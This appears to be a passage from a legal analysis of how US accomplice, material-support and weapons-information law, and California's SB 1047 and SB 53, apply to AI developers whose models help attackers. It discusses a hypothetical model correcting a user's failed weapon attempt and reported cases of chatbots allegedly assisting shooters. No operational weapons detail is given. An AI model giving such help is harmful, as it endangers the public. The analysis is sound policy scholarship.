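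Another appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads as a message. A developer seeking protection for a model's answers would have to show that they are somebody's speech, or that users have a right to receive them. Even then, a First Amendment challenge would be stronger against a rule that restricted explanations of published science than against one that restricted help for someone the developer knew was building a weapon.

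## Criminal and civil law on helping others commit attacks

Export law takes some account of what a helper knows, but criminal law gives far more weight to the helper's state of mind. To convict someone of helping with a crime, prosecutors normally have to prove that the person helped and had a guilty state of mind, such as intending the crime to succeed. Victims can sue some helpers for damages on similar grounds.

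The mental element separates accomplices from people whose ordinary work happens to be useful to a criminal. A chemistry teacher who explains a reaction to a class commits no crime if a student later uses it to poison people, however useful the lesson was. Giving the same explanation to someone who has just described a plan to poison people may be a serious crime, even though the information is in the textbook.

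AI safety definitions, like the law on helping attackers, cover the act of helping, but they mostly drop the requirement about the helper's state of mind. SB 53 requires a foreseeable risk, whatever the developer wants. This makes sense for duties that begin before any attack, when there is no attacker whose plan the developer could share. A law limited to developers who wanted attacks would cover none of the companies that legislators had in mind. But without a mental element, legislators needed other ways to exclude people such as chemistry teachers, whose ordinary work could help an attacker. Casualty thresholds, the word "materially" and exclusions for public information all help to do this.

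### The federal crimes

Section 2 of title 18 of the US Code punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime as if they had committed it. The Supreme Court held in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) that the helper must take an affirmative step to further the crime and must intend to make it easier to commit. The step can be small, since the Court explained in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that help with one part of a crime is enough. SB 53, by contrast, requires a material contribution but no intent.

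Accessory liability also requires that someone commit or attempt the crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the example of a user who plans a bank robbery with an AI agent and then decides against it. Under the common law, the developer and any human helpers would generally not be liable as accessories unless they had encouraged the user.

Section 842(p), which Congress passed in 1999, bans teaching or demonstrating how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information about this, even if no attack follows. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the offender must either intend someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence or know that the recipient intends to do so. Posting instructions in the hope that a stranger will use them for such a crime could meet the intent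 test, while the knowledge test requires a particular recipient with a plan.

The ban makes no exception for information that is already public. Before Congress passed it, the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) had reported on bomb-making information in books and pamphlets and on the internet, so legislators knew much of it was public. They relied on the mental element to protect librarians and chemistry teachers.

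Two further crimes concern "material support" for terrorism. Section 2339A covers support that the provider knows or intends will be used for certain listed crimes, including attacks with biological and chemical weapons. Section 2339B covers support for a foreign terrorist organization. The provider must know that the organization engages in terrorism or that the government has designated it a terrorist organization, but need not intend to further any attack.

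The same definition of support applies to both crimes and includes money, weapons, training, and "expert advice or assistance". The official text on GovInfo defines training as teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge", and expert advice or assistance as help "derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge".

This resembles SB 53's "expert-level assistance", but the terrorism statutes define the help by its source, while "expert-level" seems to describe its quality. A simple safety tip from a chemistry manual derives from scientific knowledge, so it could qualify under the terrorism statutes even if any first-year student could have given it. In the test case, the correction of the user's failed attempt would clearly derive from specialized knowledge, but the AI's developer could still argue that it fell short of an expert's standard.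 The statutes' definition of training also separates teaching someone chemistry from teaching them a particular procedure, a distinction that SB 53 lacks.

| Rule | Help | State of mind | Must a crime follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting (section 2) | any act that furthers the crime | intent to help it succeed | yes, or an attempt that is itself a crime |
| Weapons information (section 842(p)) | teaching or distributing information | intent that someone use it for violence, or knowledge that the recipient plans to | no |
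| Support for listed crimes (section 2339A) | material support, including training and expert advice | knowledge or intent that it will be used for such a crime | no |
| Support for terrorist groups (section 2339B) | the same | knowledge of what the group is | no |
| SB 53's definition | material contribution, with expert-level assistance for CBRN weapons | none, though the risk must be foreseeable | no |

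### When the help consists of words

In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court considered how far the government can punish help that consists only of speech. Activists wanted to teach members of the PKK, a Kurdish group that the US government lists as a terrorist organization, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. They argued that the First Amendment protected this teaching and that section 2339B should apply only to people who intended to further terrorism.

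The Court ruled against them six to three. Congress had required knowledge about the organization, and the Court declined to add a requirement of intent. It reasoned that even peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. The ban applied to services that people provided to the group or coordinated with it, but the statute did not stop anyone from speaking independently in the group's favour.

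A chatbot developer could therefore break section 2339B by knowingly serving a listed organization, even if the model only drafted the organization's letters. The ruling matters much less for the test case, because the user there belongs to no such organization. Section 2339A might still apply, but only if the developer knew or intended that its help would be used for the attack.

Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997) is a closer precedent for general instructions given to strangers. Paladin had published a manual for contract killers, and a man who followed much of its advice murdered three people. Their relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. For the purposes of its motion to end the case, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the lawsuit, and Paladin later settled.

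The publisher did not know the killer, so the case shows that a helper can be liable to the victims of a reader it has never met. However, the court relied heavily on Paladin's intent. It thought a jury could have inferred that intent from the book and its marketing, even without Paladin's concession. It also warned that the First Amendment might bar liability when a publisher merely foresees or knows that someone could misuse its information. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for weapons help is in a much better position than Paladin, even if the model sometimes fails to refuse.

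### How much help is substantial

Civil courts often require "substantial assistance" before they hold someone liable for helping another person cause harm. The leading case, Halberstam v. Welch (1983), concerned a burglar who killed a doctor during a break-in. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, had lived with him for five years and kept the books for his sales of stolen goods. Hamilton was not at the burglary and did not plan the killing, but the federal appeals court in Washington held her liable for the death because she knew she was helping an unlawful business and violence was a foreseeable result of burglary.

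The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) sets out the test from Halberstam. The person who received the help must have committed a wrongful act that caused injury. The helper must have been generally aware of playing a part in something unlawful and have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act. Courts weigh six factors to decide whether the assistance was substantial. The table applies them to Hamilton and to the developer in the test case, assuming nobody at the company had read the user's conversations.

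| Factor | Hamilton | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act assisted | a burglary business that depended on selling stolen goods | a weapons attack that depended on technical knowledge |
| Amount of assistance | regular bookkeeping and secretarial work | arranging facts and correcting a mistake |
| Presence at the wrong | absent | absent |
| Relation to the wrongdoer | lived with him | served him as one of millions of customers |
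| State of mind | knew the business was unlawful | knew nothing about this user |
| Duration | five years | as long as the conversations lasted |

The developer's help might be more useful to the attacker than Hamilton's was to the burglar, but that alone would not decide whether the developer is liable. Courts weigh the amount of help and the helper's knowledge together, and strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. But if the developer knew nothing about the user, there is hardly any knowledge for a court to weigh.

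The Twitter case shows that a company can know about misuse and still not be liable. In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a 2016 law that lets victims of international terrorism sue those who knowingly give substantial assistance. The family alleged that ISIS recruited and raised money on the companies' platforms, that recommendation algorithms spread its posts, and that the companies knew this and removed too little ISIS content.

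The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted that the companies were generally aware of their role in ISIS's activities, but found that they had treated ISIS like any other user and had no significant connection to the nightclub attack. The family complained mainly that the companies had failed to act, but identified no duty to cut off customers who used the service unlawfully. The Court feared that ruling for the family would make any communications provider liable for whatever wrongdoers did with its service.

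An AI developer cannot rely on all of this reasoning. The Court described the algorithms as neutral towards content other people posted, and the family did not allege that the gunman had planned the attack on the platforms. The model in the test case wrote its own advice and tailored it to the user's attempt to build a weapon, which looks much more like active help.

### Knowing that some customers are criminals

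In the Smith & Wesson case, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that traffickers bought from US dealers and supplied to drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had knowingly broken the law. It alleged that they aided and abetted illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew to be corrupt, failing to supervise dealers, and designing guns that appealed to cartel members.

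The Court unanimously rejected this claim too. Mexico had not identified specific illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and its complaint did not name the corrupt dealers. Knowing that some unidentified dealers broke the law was indifference, not assistance. The designs also appealed to many lawful buyers. Legal scholars disagreed about the case. *Amicus Brief of Dean Erwin Chemerinsky and Professor Christopher Kutz* (2025) supported Mexico, while *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) calls the ruling correct.

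Suppose a developer has 500 million users and estimates that 50 of them will seriously seek help with a weapon this year, but cannot tell which ones. Under the Court's reasoning, the estimate alone would not make the developer an accomplice, because an ordinary merchant is not liable simply for knowing that some customers will misuse its goods. The estimate would not satisfy section 842(p) either, because the developer does not want the attacks and does not know that any particular user is planning one. Under SB 53, however, the same estimate is a reason to investigate the risk.

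The Court contrasted the gun manufacturers with the mail-order pharmacy in Direct Sales Co. v. United States (1943). The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when a typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By weight, this was at least 300 times the usual amount. The pharmacy also offered special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods and carried on after warnings from law enforcement. Together, these facts showed that it had joined the doctor's illegal business.

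In March 2026 the Supreme Court went further in a copyright case, Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment. Record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after being notified that their accounts were being used for piracy. The Court reversed the finding of contributory liability. Stanford Fair Use's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* summarizes the new rule, under which a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) explains that a provider is not liable merely for continuing the service while knowing about the infringement.

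The ruling matters here partly because lower courts had long held people liable for knowingly making a "material contribution" to someone else's infringement. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but would have kept that test. The decision does not repeal or define "materially contribute" in SB 53, a phrase that California's legislature chose expressly and attached to disclosure duties, whereas courts developed the copyright test. But a developer sued for aiding an attack will surely cite Cox, and a court may find it persuasive even outside copyright law.

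### Warnings about a particular user

The developer's position changes if it learns about a specific user's plan. Suppose its monitoring system flags the conversations in the test case, and an employee reads them while the user is still building the weapon. The developer could respond in several ways.

If the company closes the account, it clearly does not intend the attack to succeed. If it leaves the account open and the model keeps answering, the company knows what the user intends, so prosecutors could argue that every further explanation breaks section 842(p). Aiding and abetting would be harder to prove, because in Rosemond the Supreme Court expressly left open whether a gun dealer who knows but does not care that a customer will commit a crime has the necessary intent. If the company also gave the user special access or technical support, the case would resemble Direct Sales.

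Earlier prosecutions suggest that ignoring warnings is often not enough, by itself, for a conviction. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, compares two of them. Prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings from officials, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, had edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting around the site's rules. Two Backpage executives pleaded guilty, and a jury later convicted three others.

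A company that ignores specific warnings might also commit a crime without being anyone's accomplice. The guide cites People v. Knoller, in which a California woman's dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they were out of control or threatening. California's Supreme Court held that a murder conviction required her to know that her conduct endangered someone's life, but not to intend to kill. According to Just Security, a developer could face similar charges if it repeatedly received credible warnings of specific, imminent harm and chose not to use feasible safeguards.

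Lawsuits over a shooting in Canada may test some of these ideas. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, among other claims. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June, but the shooter opened another. One complaint alleges that an automated system had flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning", and that managers rejected the safety team's advice to notify the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) also reports allegations that officials responsible for public relations overruled the safety team. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

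Unlike Mexico's complaint, the alleged alert concerned an identifiable person. But failing to call the police is an omission, and omissions rarely count as aiding and abetting unless the company had a duty to act. Closing the account also suggests that OpenAI did not want an attack to succeed.

The model's later responses may matter more. On December 3 a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the exceptions include "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. If the model gave such advice through the second account, the plaintiffs could point to active help. They would still need to connect that help to what OpenAI knew. If nobody at the company realized that both accounts belonged to the same person,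 the people who knew about the danger were not knowingly providing the help.

The Supreme Court's cases may not control the result, because state courts can define civil aiding and abetting for themselves. Many hold a defendant liable for substantially assisting a wrong it actually knew about, even if it did not want the wrong to succeed. The families can also sue for negligence, which requires neither knowledge nor intent.

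### The model's words and the company's knowledge

A human tutor who heard the user's plan and then gave the help in the test case could go to prison. The model received the same information and gave the same help, but no one at the company knew. Prosecutors therefore have a reason to argue that the model's conduct, or even its knowledge, should be attributed to the developer.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has come close to making this argument. In April 2026 he opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The alleged gunman had used ChatGPT. In his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), he said that "if ChatGPT were a person", it would face murder charges. FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* quotes him acknowledging that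 ChatGPT is not a person but adding that corporate criminal liability is not new.

The best precedent for this view is New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States (1909). The Supreme Court held that a company can be guilty of a crime its employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. According to Just Security, courts may extend this rule as companies let AI systems make more decisions. Answering questions is a chatbot's job, and the company earns money from it. A developer could reply that it trained the model to refuse weapons requests, but employers are sometimes liable even for acts they have forbidden.

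The comparison with an employee is weaker for the mental element. A court can attribute an employee's intentions to the employer, but no court has established that a model has intentions in the legal sense. If a model has none, there is nothing to attribute. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about fares, but the claim was negligent misrepresentation, which requires no intent to mislead. The case therefore supports treating a chatbot's statements as the company's own, but not attributing intent to the company through its chatbot.

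A court could adopt that division for weapons cases too. The model's answer would count as the company's own act of distributing information under section 842(p), but prosecutors would have to prove that someone at the company had the guilty knowledge. This is the most defensible reading of current law because it does not require a court to decide what a model knows. But a company could avoid knowledge by letting software handle every alert. The willful blindness doctrine would cover a company that did this to avoid learning about crimes, but probably not one that had too few staff to read its alerts.

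Uthmeier wants legislation to settle the matter. His proposal would punish corporations when their chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* lists heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring among the penalties. A statute could avoid the problem of the model's intentions by defining the offence by what the chatbot does. It would then need to specify how much help counts as taking part in a crime, just as the AI safety laws do.

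### Whether AI laws should borrow the mental element

The case for requiring knowledge or intent is strongest when the penalty is prison or ruinous damages. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* argues that broad liability would make developers block whole subjects, because they cannot review every sentence their models produce. A chemistry student would then be denied an explanation because another user might misuse it. Just Security quotes a Justice Department official's assurance in August 2025 that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for others' misuse if they have "no criminal intent".

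*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, treats the user as the main offender and the provider as a possible accomplice, depending on the provider's intent or its knowledge of the likely consequences. Properties of the system can make that intent or knowledge easier or harder to prove. In a weapons case, a model deliberately trained to answer dangerous questions would be much better evidence of intent than a general model whose safeguards failed.

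Others worry that strict mental requirements leave victims without a remedy and companies without a reason to act. According to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, Sotomayor raised both concerns in Cox. Courts can also read the law more favorably to plaintiffs. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes a ruling that let an aiding-and-abetting claim against Google proceed because Google had supplied specialized computing infrastructure to the chatbot company Character.AI. The court considered this more than a generic business service. The claim did not concern a weapons attack, and surviving an early motion does not mean the plaintiff will win, but the ruling shows that a general-purpose supplier cannot always get such a case dismissed at the start.

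Borrowing the mental element for duties to test models and plan safeguards would be a mistake, because it would excuse a careless developer and reward one that avoided learning what its model could do. A knowledge requirement would better suit a narrower duty to warn the authorities once an employee learns that a particular user is preparing an attack. The Supreme Court noted in the Twitter case that the plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off dangerous customers. Legislators could create a duty to report such customers and make clear, as SB 53's 24-hour rule does not, that it applies before anyone is hurt.

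## Information that is already public, and public facts put together

Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 depends on the developer's intent, so both exclude public information to protect a developer whose model only repeats what anyone could easily read in a library. The two exclusions are similar but compare the model's output with different things.

### Two baselines

The final text of SB 1047, as AGORA reproduces it, excludes harm from information a model provides that is otherwise "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes risk from information that is otherwise publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". Each clause also limits which sources count as making the information public.

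| Question | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible to whom? | an ordinary person | the public, with no particular person in mind |
| With how much effort? | a reasonable amount | not specified |
| In what form? | not specified | a substantially similar one |
| From which sources? | any except covered models and versions made from them | any except foundation models |

Suppose a model quotes a paragraph from a dissertation that almost nobody has read and that is held in only one library open to the public. SB 53 excludes the paragraph, because the public can get it in the same form. SB 1047 probably doesn't, because an ordinary person could not reasonably have found it. If the model instead combines 40 popular web pages into one set of instructions, SB 1047 may exclude the instructions, because an ordinary person could have found every page, while SB 53 may not, because no page resembles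 the instructions.

SB 53 and SB 1047 also differ on which sources count as public. SB 53 excludes every foundation model, which it defines as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. SB 1047 excludes only covered models and their derivatives, so a smaller chatbot could count as a public source. A web page found with a search engine counts under both, but a summary above the search results would not count under SB 53 if a foundation model wrote it.

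Neither law defines "publicly accessible", whereas export law lists ways of publishing, such as libraries and subscriptions. The lack of a definition could matter if a model reproduces a web page that its author has since deleted. The page was public when the developer collected it, but both clauses require that the information "is" accessible, which suggests that a deleted page no longer counts.

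SB 53's exclusion for public information is also hard to apply to answers that mix public and non-public information. Suppose a developer estimates that the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 if its model answers everything, and 1 in 12,000 if the model only repeats public passages. If the exclusion works by subtraction, only the difference, 1 in 60,000, counts towards catastrophic risk. The law does not specify whether developers should subtract.

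### How the exclusions came about

SB 1047's exclusion was much broader at first. The June 2024 text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis required only that the information be "otherwise publicly accessible". It did not require that an ordinary person be able to access the information, and it did not limit the sources, so a developer could have pointed to a rival's covered model as a source.

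Calvin, the lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explained that the August amendment limited the exclusion to information that people could find without highly specialized skills. His example of a harm that would still count was using "the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers" to make and release a weapon. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives an example that would not count, a weapons "cookbook" that anyone could find with a search engine.

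Legislators added SB 53's exclusion after July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and the floor analysis *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) both describe it as covering information in "substantially the same form" as a publicly available source. "The same" suggests a closer match than "similar" and would make the exclusion narrower. But both descriptions omit the limit on foundation models, so they are not careful paraphrases of the clause.

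### The dispute over the "ordinary person"

In 2024, people debated online whether the words "ordinary person" in SB 1047 widened or narrowed developers' liability. Some supporters had reassured developers that public information didn't count. Critics replied that a developer could still be liable for a published fact that an ordinary person could not have accessed. They added that the ordinary person of negligence law knows that ice makes roads slippery, but may know very little about biology or computers.

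Under the critics' interpretation, a developer could be liable because its model explained difficult science unusually well. One critic compared the model to a popular science lecturer on YouTube. Free-speech principles would protect the lecturer if a viewer used the lectures to build a weapon, so punishing the developer of a model that taught equally well seemed inconsistent to the critic.

Defenders of the bill answered that the clause depends on what an ordinary person can access, not on what that person already knows. Ordinary people can ask smaller AI models to find and explain most of what is in print, and those models count as sources under SB 1047. A covered model would therefore have to do something close to original intellectual work for its output to fall outside the exclusion.

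Even then, a court would have to decide whether the model materially enabled the harm before holding the developer liable. The model might not have done so if the attacker could cheaply have hired an unscrupulous expert instead. The defenders also rejected the comparison with a lecturer. They argued that a chatbot answers one person's questions, as a private tutor does, and that the police would investigate a tutor who guided a pupil through making a weapon.

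The critics were right that the amendment widened developers' responsibility beyond the June text, and Calvin's explanation confirms that the sponsors wanted this. But the defenders' point about smaller models is now stronger. Anthropic's account of its 2026 training suggests that some of the most capable current models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, they would not be covered models, and SB 1047 would treat them as public sources. The exclusion could then cover the expert synthesis that Calvin expected it to leave out.

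A lawyer could object that a model doesn't make information reasonably accessible if it refuses to provide it. The objection holds for a closed model with good safeguards, but not for an open-weight model if anyone can download a copy without safeguards.

### The mosaic problem

A collection of information can be secret even if every part of it is public. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a study of US secrecy rules first published in 1992, quotes a federal appeals court's comparison of intelligence gathering to "the construction of a mosaic". Analysts fit together thousands of harmless-looking pieces of information until they can see what someone was hiding. Lawyers call this the mosaic problem.

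A model can help its user by selecting and combining public information. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and public sources give three conflicting versions of each step, only one of which works. There are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. A model that lists the ten correct versions reveals no new fact about any step, but it rules out the 59,048 that would fail.

How much the list helps depends on whether the user can test the steps separately. If so, the user could identify all ten correct versions in at most 30 trials. If the user can test only the finished product, finding the right combination could take tens of thousands of attempts, and the list could allow someone who would otherwise give up to succeed.

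A beginner who has collected 40 papers may not know which to read first, which are out of date, or whether a relevant one is missing. An expert can answer these questions using only public papers, and so can a capable model.

### Four kinds of output

The table applies both exclusions to four outputs. The first three rows assume that the original sources are public and that no AI model wrote them.

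| Output | Does SB 1047's exclusion apply? | Does SB 53's exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A copied passage | yes, if an ordinary person could reasonably have found it | yes, however obscure the source |
| A paraphrase | yes, on the same condition | probably, if it stays close to the original |
| A synthesis of scattered sources | disputed, but probably not if it took expertise | probably not, unless a similar synthesis is already public |
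| A correction of one user's mistake | probably not | probably not |

How SB 53 treats a paraphrase depends on what "form" means. If it meant exact wording, copying a dangerous passage would be legally safer than summarizing it, which can't be what legislators wanted. The word more likely refers to how detailed and usable the information is. A summary of a technical article would then be similar in form, but plain instructions for a beginner based on that article might not be.

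A developer whose model combined public facts could argue under SB 1047 that "the information" means each separate fact, and that each was easy to find. Calvin's example contradicts this, but a court would not have to follow a sponsor's explanation. The argument is weaker under SB 53, because a single fact rarely has a form similar to that of a complete procedure. SB 53's clause also refers to "a source", which suggests that one source must contain the information. Courts often read a singular word to include the plural, but 40 separate pages would still not resemble the finished instructions.

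The correction raises the question of whether advice about one person's attempt is "information" at all. Suppose a driver tells a chatbot that their car stalls on cold mornings. If the model repeats the cause given in the owner's manual, the driver has received public information. But if the driver also describes five recent repairs, and the model works out that one of them caused the fault, that answer isn't in any manual.

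The answer is information in the ordinary sense, because it tells the driver something true or false. It is also a service, like a mechanic's diagnosis. The exclusion does not apply on either view, because the diagnosis is either information that is not publicly accessible or not information at all. A developer could reply that the model only applied a public rule to facts the user supplied. This reply is convincing when the rule is a line in the manual, but much less so when the model had to work out which of many rules applied.

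SB 53's wording supports treating assistance and information separately. Its weapons clause refers to "assistance" and its exclusion to "information", and courts usually assume that legislators use different words for different things. (In the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, "not publicly available" describes the assistance.) Under SB 53, the developer in the test case would therefore find it harder to exclude the correction of the failed attempt than the arrangement of published facts. The state would still have to show that the help was expert-level and the contribution material.

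### How secrecy law treats a compilation

US secrecy law has an explicit rule for public facts that become sensitive in combination. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set the rules for classifying national security information. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that itself qualifies for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

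Courts had accepted similar reasoning under earlier orders. The 1992 study describes a reporter's request for the readiness ratings of the Army's 168 major combat units. An Army regulation treated a single unit's ratings as unclassified, and a trial court ordered the Army to release the ratings for all 168, noting that different people could each request one unit's ratings. In Taylor v. Department of the Army (1982), an appeals court reversed that decision, partly because it accepted that the full set was more sensitive than its parts.

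In 1978, a court let the government withhold a chronological list of the titles of National Security Council papers, including the unclassified titles. But it left open the possibility of a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Apparently the order could reveal something that the titles alone did not, as the order of a set of instructions can.

The study is sceptical of classifying compilations. It argues that a secret whole must contain at least one secret piece, since otherwise an adversary could collect the pieces and assemble them. It also argues that disclosing one unclassified item does no damage, so disclosing many does none either. The ten-step procedure shows the weakness of the second argument, because harmless facts may be dangerous when combined.

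The study avoids much of this difficulty by distinguishing clerical compilations from expert ones. A clerk can copy public names and addresses into an alphabetical directory without adding knowledge. An expert who selects the reliable figures from many conflicting ones adds something new, which officials can classify. The study compares this to trade secret law, which lets a company protect a unique combination of publicly known parts if the combination gives it a competitive advantage.

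An AI statute could use the same distinction, so that its exclusion covered a list anyone could have copied out but not a selection that required expertise. Legislators could also borrow the order's second condition, so that the exclusion would not apply if the output revealed a relationship not found in any public source.

AI laws should not, however, adopt secrecy law's assumption about who receives the information. According to the study, officials must assume that the recipient is highly qualified and knows everything unclassified on the subject. Such a person might learn nothing from a synthesis of public facts that would greatly expand what a beginner could do. The assumption suits a government worried about foreign weapons laboratories, but AI laws are also meant to address novices.

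The order has other limits as a template. It covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. An authorized official must decide to classify the information and be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and officials must not classify information if they seriously doubt the need. The order's sanctions apply to government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees. A private company acting on its own therefore does not break the order when its AI model combines public papers.

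Secrecy law also works on documents that an official can read and mark. A model writes a new compilation for each user, so nobody can review them all in advance. A developer would have to assess the model's abilities rather than any particular text, by testing whether it tends to produce dangerous compilations.

### A baseline that moves

A public-information exclusion covers more as more information becomes public, and AI models speed this up. People post model-written answers online and download open-weight models that can give similar answers offline. If all of this counted as public, each new model would make it easier for the developer of the next one to claim the exclusion.

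SB 53 handles open-weight models well because no foundation model, whatever its size, counts as a public source. SB 1047's protection was weaker and would have shrunk over time. As computing became cheaper, more models would have fallen below its $100 million cost threshold, and developers of larger models could have cited those models as public sources.

SB 1047's definitions also had a gap for modified models. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a developer could have argued that a cheaply altered copy of a rival's open-weight model was an outside source. A court would probably have rejected this argument, reasoning that such a copy was still a covered model, but the text does not settle the point.

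Neither clause deals clearly with model-written text on the web. Suppose a user posts a chatbot's dangerous answer on a website, and a year later another company's model gives the same answer. A website is not a foundation model, so on a literal reading the second company can claim SB 53's exclusion, unless "source" means where the information originally came from. That second reading fits the purpose of the limit better, but it is seldom possible to tell from a web page whether a person or a model wrote it.

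The word "otherwise" gives some protection when an answer is public only because someone posted this model's own output, since the information is then hardly accessible "otherwise" than through the model. This argument does not help when the posted text came from another developer's model.

The clauses also set no date by which information must have been public. After an attack, the advice that the attacker received might appear in newspapers or court records, and a developer could then describe it as public. A court should reject that argument, but legislators could have prevented it by requiring that the information was public before the model supplied it. Under the secrecy order, classified information does not automatically lose its status when someone leaks it, whereas a stolen document could become part of the baseline under the California clauses as soon as a thief posted it. The EU's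 Code of Practice avoids these disputes because it has no public-information exclusion.

### For and against the exclusions

The free speech argument is strongest for copied passages. A government has little reason to penalize a company because its model repeated a page from a book that any public library would lend. Without an exclusion for public information, developers might also block whole subjects, which the Free Speech Center sees as a danger of broad liability.

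Supporters of an exclusion can also appeal to fairness. A search engine that leads someone to a dangerous page does not have to publish a risk assessment under SB 53, so it seems odd to count the same page against a chatbot. *SB 1047 is Amended*, an essay by a critic of the bill, makes a broader comparison, to a hypothetical 1984 law making computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with their machines. It argues that such a law would have left the industry worse off. The comparison overstates what SB 1047 did, partly because the bill excluded some public information and required only reasonable care, but it explains why developers wanted such limits.

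Opponents of the exclusions can reply that laws like SB 53 hardly need them. A passage that anyone could find in a minute is unlikely to be expert-level assistance or a material contribution, so it would fall outside the definition anyway. In their view, the exclusion matters mainly when public information made a real difference to an attacker, which is when the law should apply. Developers could answer that an express rule is still useful, because comparing a passage with its source is easier than predicting how a judge will interpret "material".

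A broad exclusion would also leave much of the danger that worried legislators outside the law. Models learn largely from public text, so many of their answers combine public facts. If courts treated every combination as public, the law would cover little beyond unpublished secrets and new discoveries. The comparison with search engines fails here too, because users of a traditional search engine have to choose between the pages, put them in order and work out why an attempt failed.

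The case for an exclusion is therefore strongest when a model copies or closely paraphrases public information, and weakest when it synthesizes or corrects it. SB 53 separates these cases fairly well by requiring that the information be public in a "substantially similar form". Its main weakness is that it also excludes obscure passages. If a model finds the one useful paragraph in a forgotten dissertation, it has done the search for its user, but SB 53 excludes the result because the paragraph was public. SB 1047 would probably have covered that help, because its exclusion was limited to what an ordinary person could reasonably access.

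## Ordinary people, non-experts and experts as the measure of help

The value of a model's help also depends on who receives it. The 2023 executive order named the recipient, since its weapons example concerned lowering the barrier for "non-experts". SB 53 instead sets a standard for the help, which must be "expert-level assistance". (The "ordinary person" in SB 1047 was only a test of what information people could find.)

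In the enacted text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53's definition doesn't specify who receives the help. The same expert-level answer might transform a beginner's plan but add nothing to that of a team of weapons scientists. The definition can take account of that difference only through the separate requirement that the model "materially contribute" to the harm.

### Three meanings of "expert-level"

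SB 53 does not define "expert-level". The phrase could mean:

- help as good as an expert would have given;
- help that would be useful to an expert;
- help that only an expert could have given.

Suppose someone burns a hand on a pan, and a chatbot tells them to hold it under cool running water. A doctor would have given the same advice, so the help is as good as an expert's. But the advice is also in first-aid leaflets, so it didn't have to come from an expert, and it is useless to a doctor, who already knows it.

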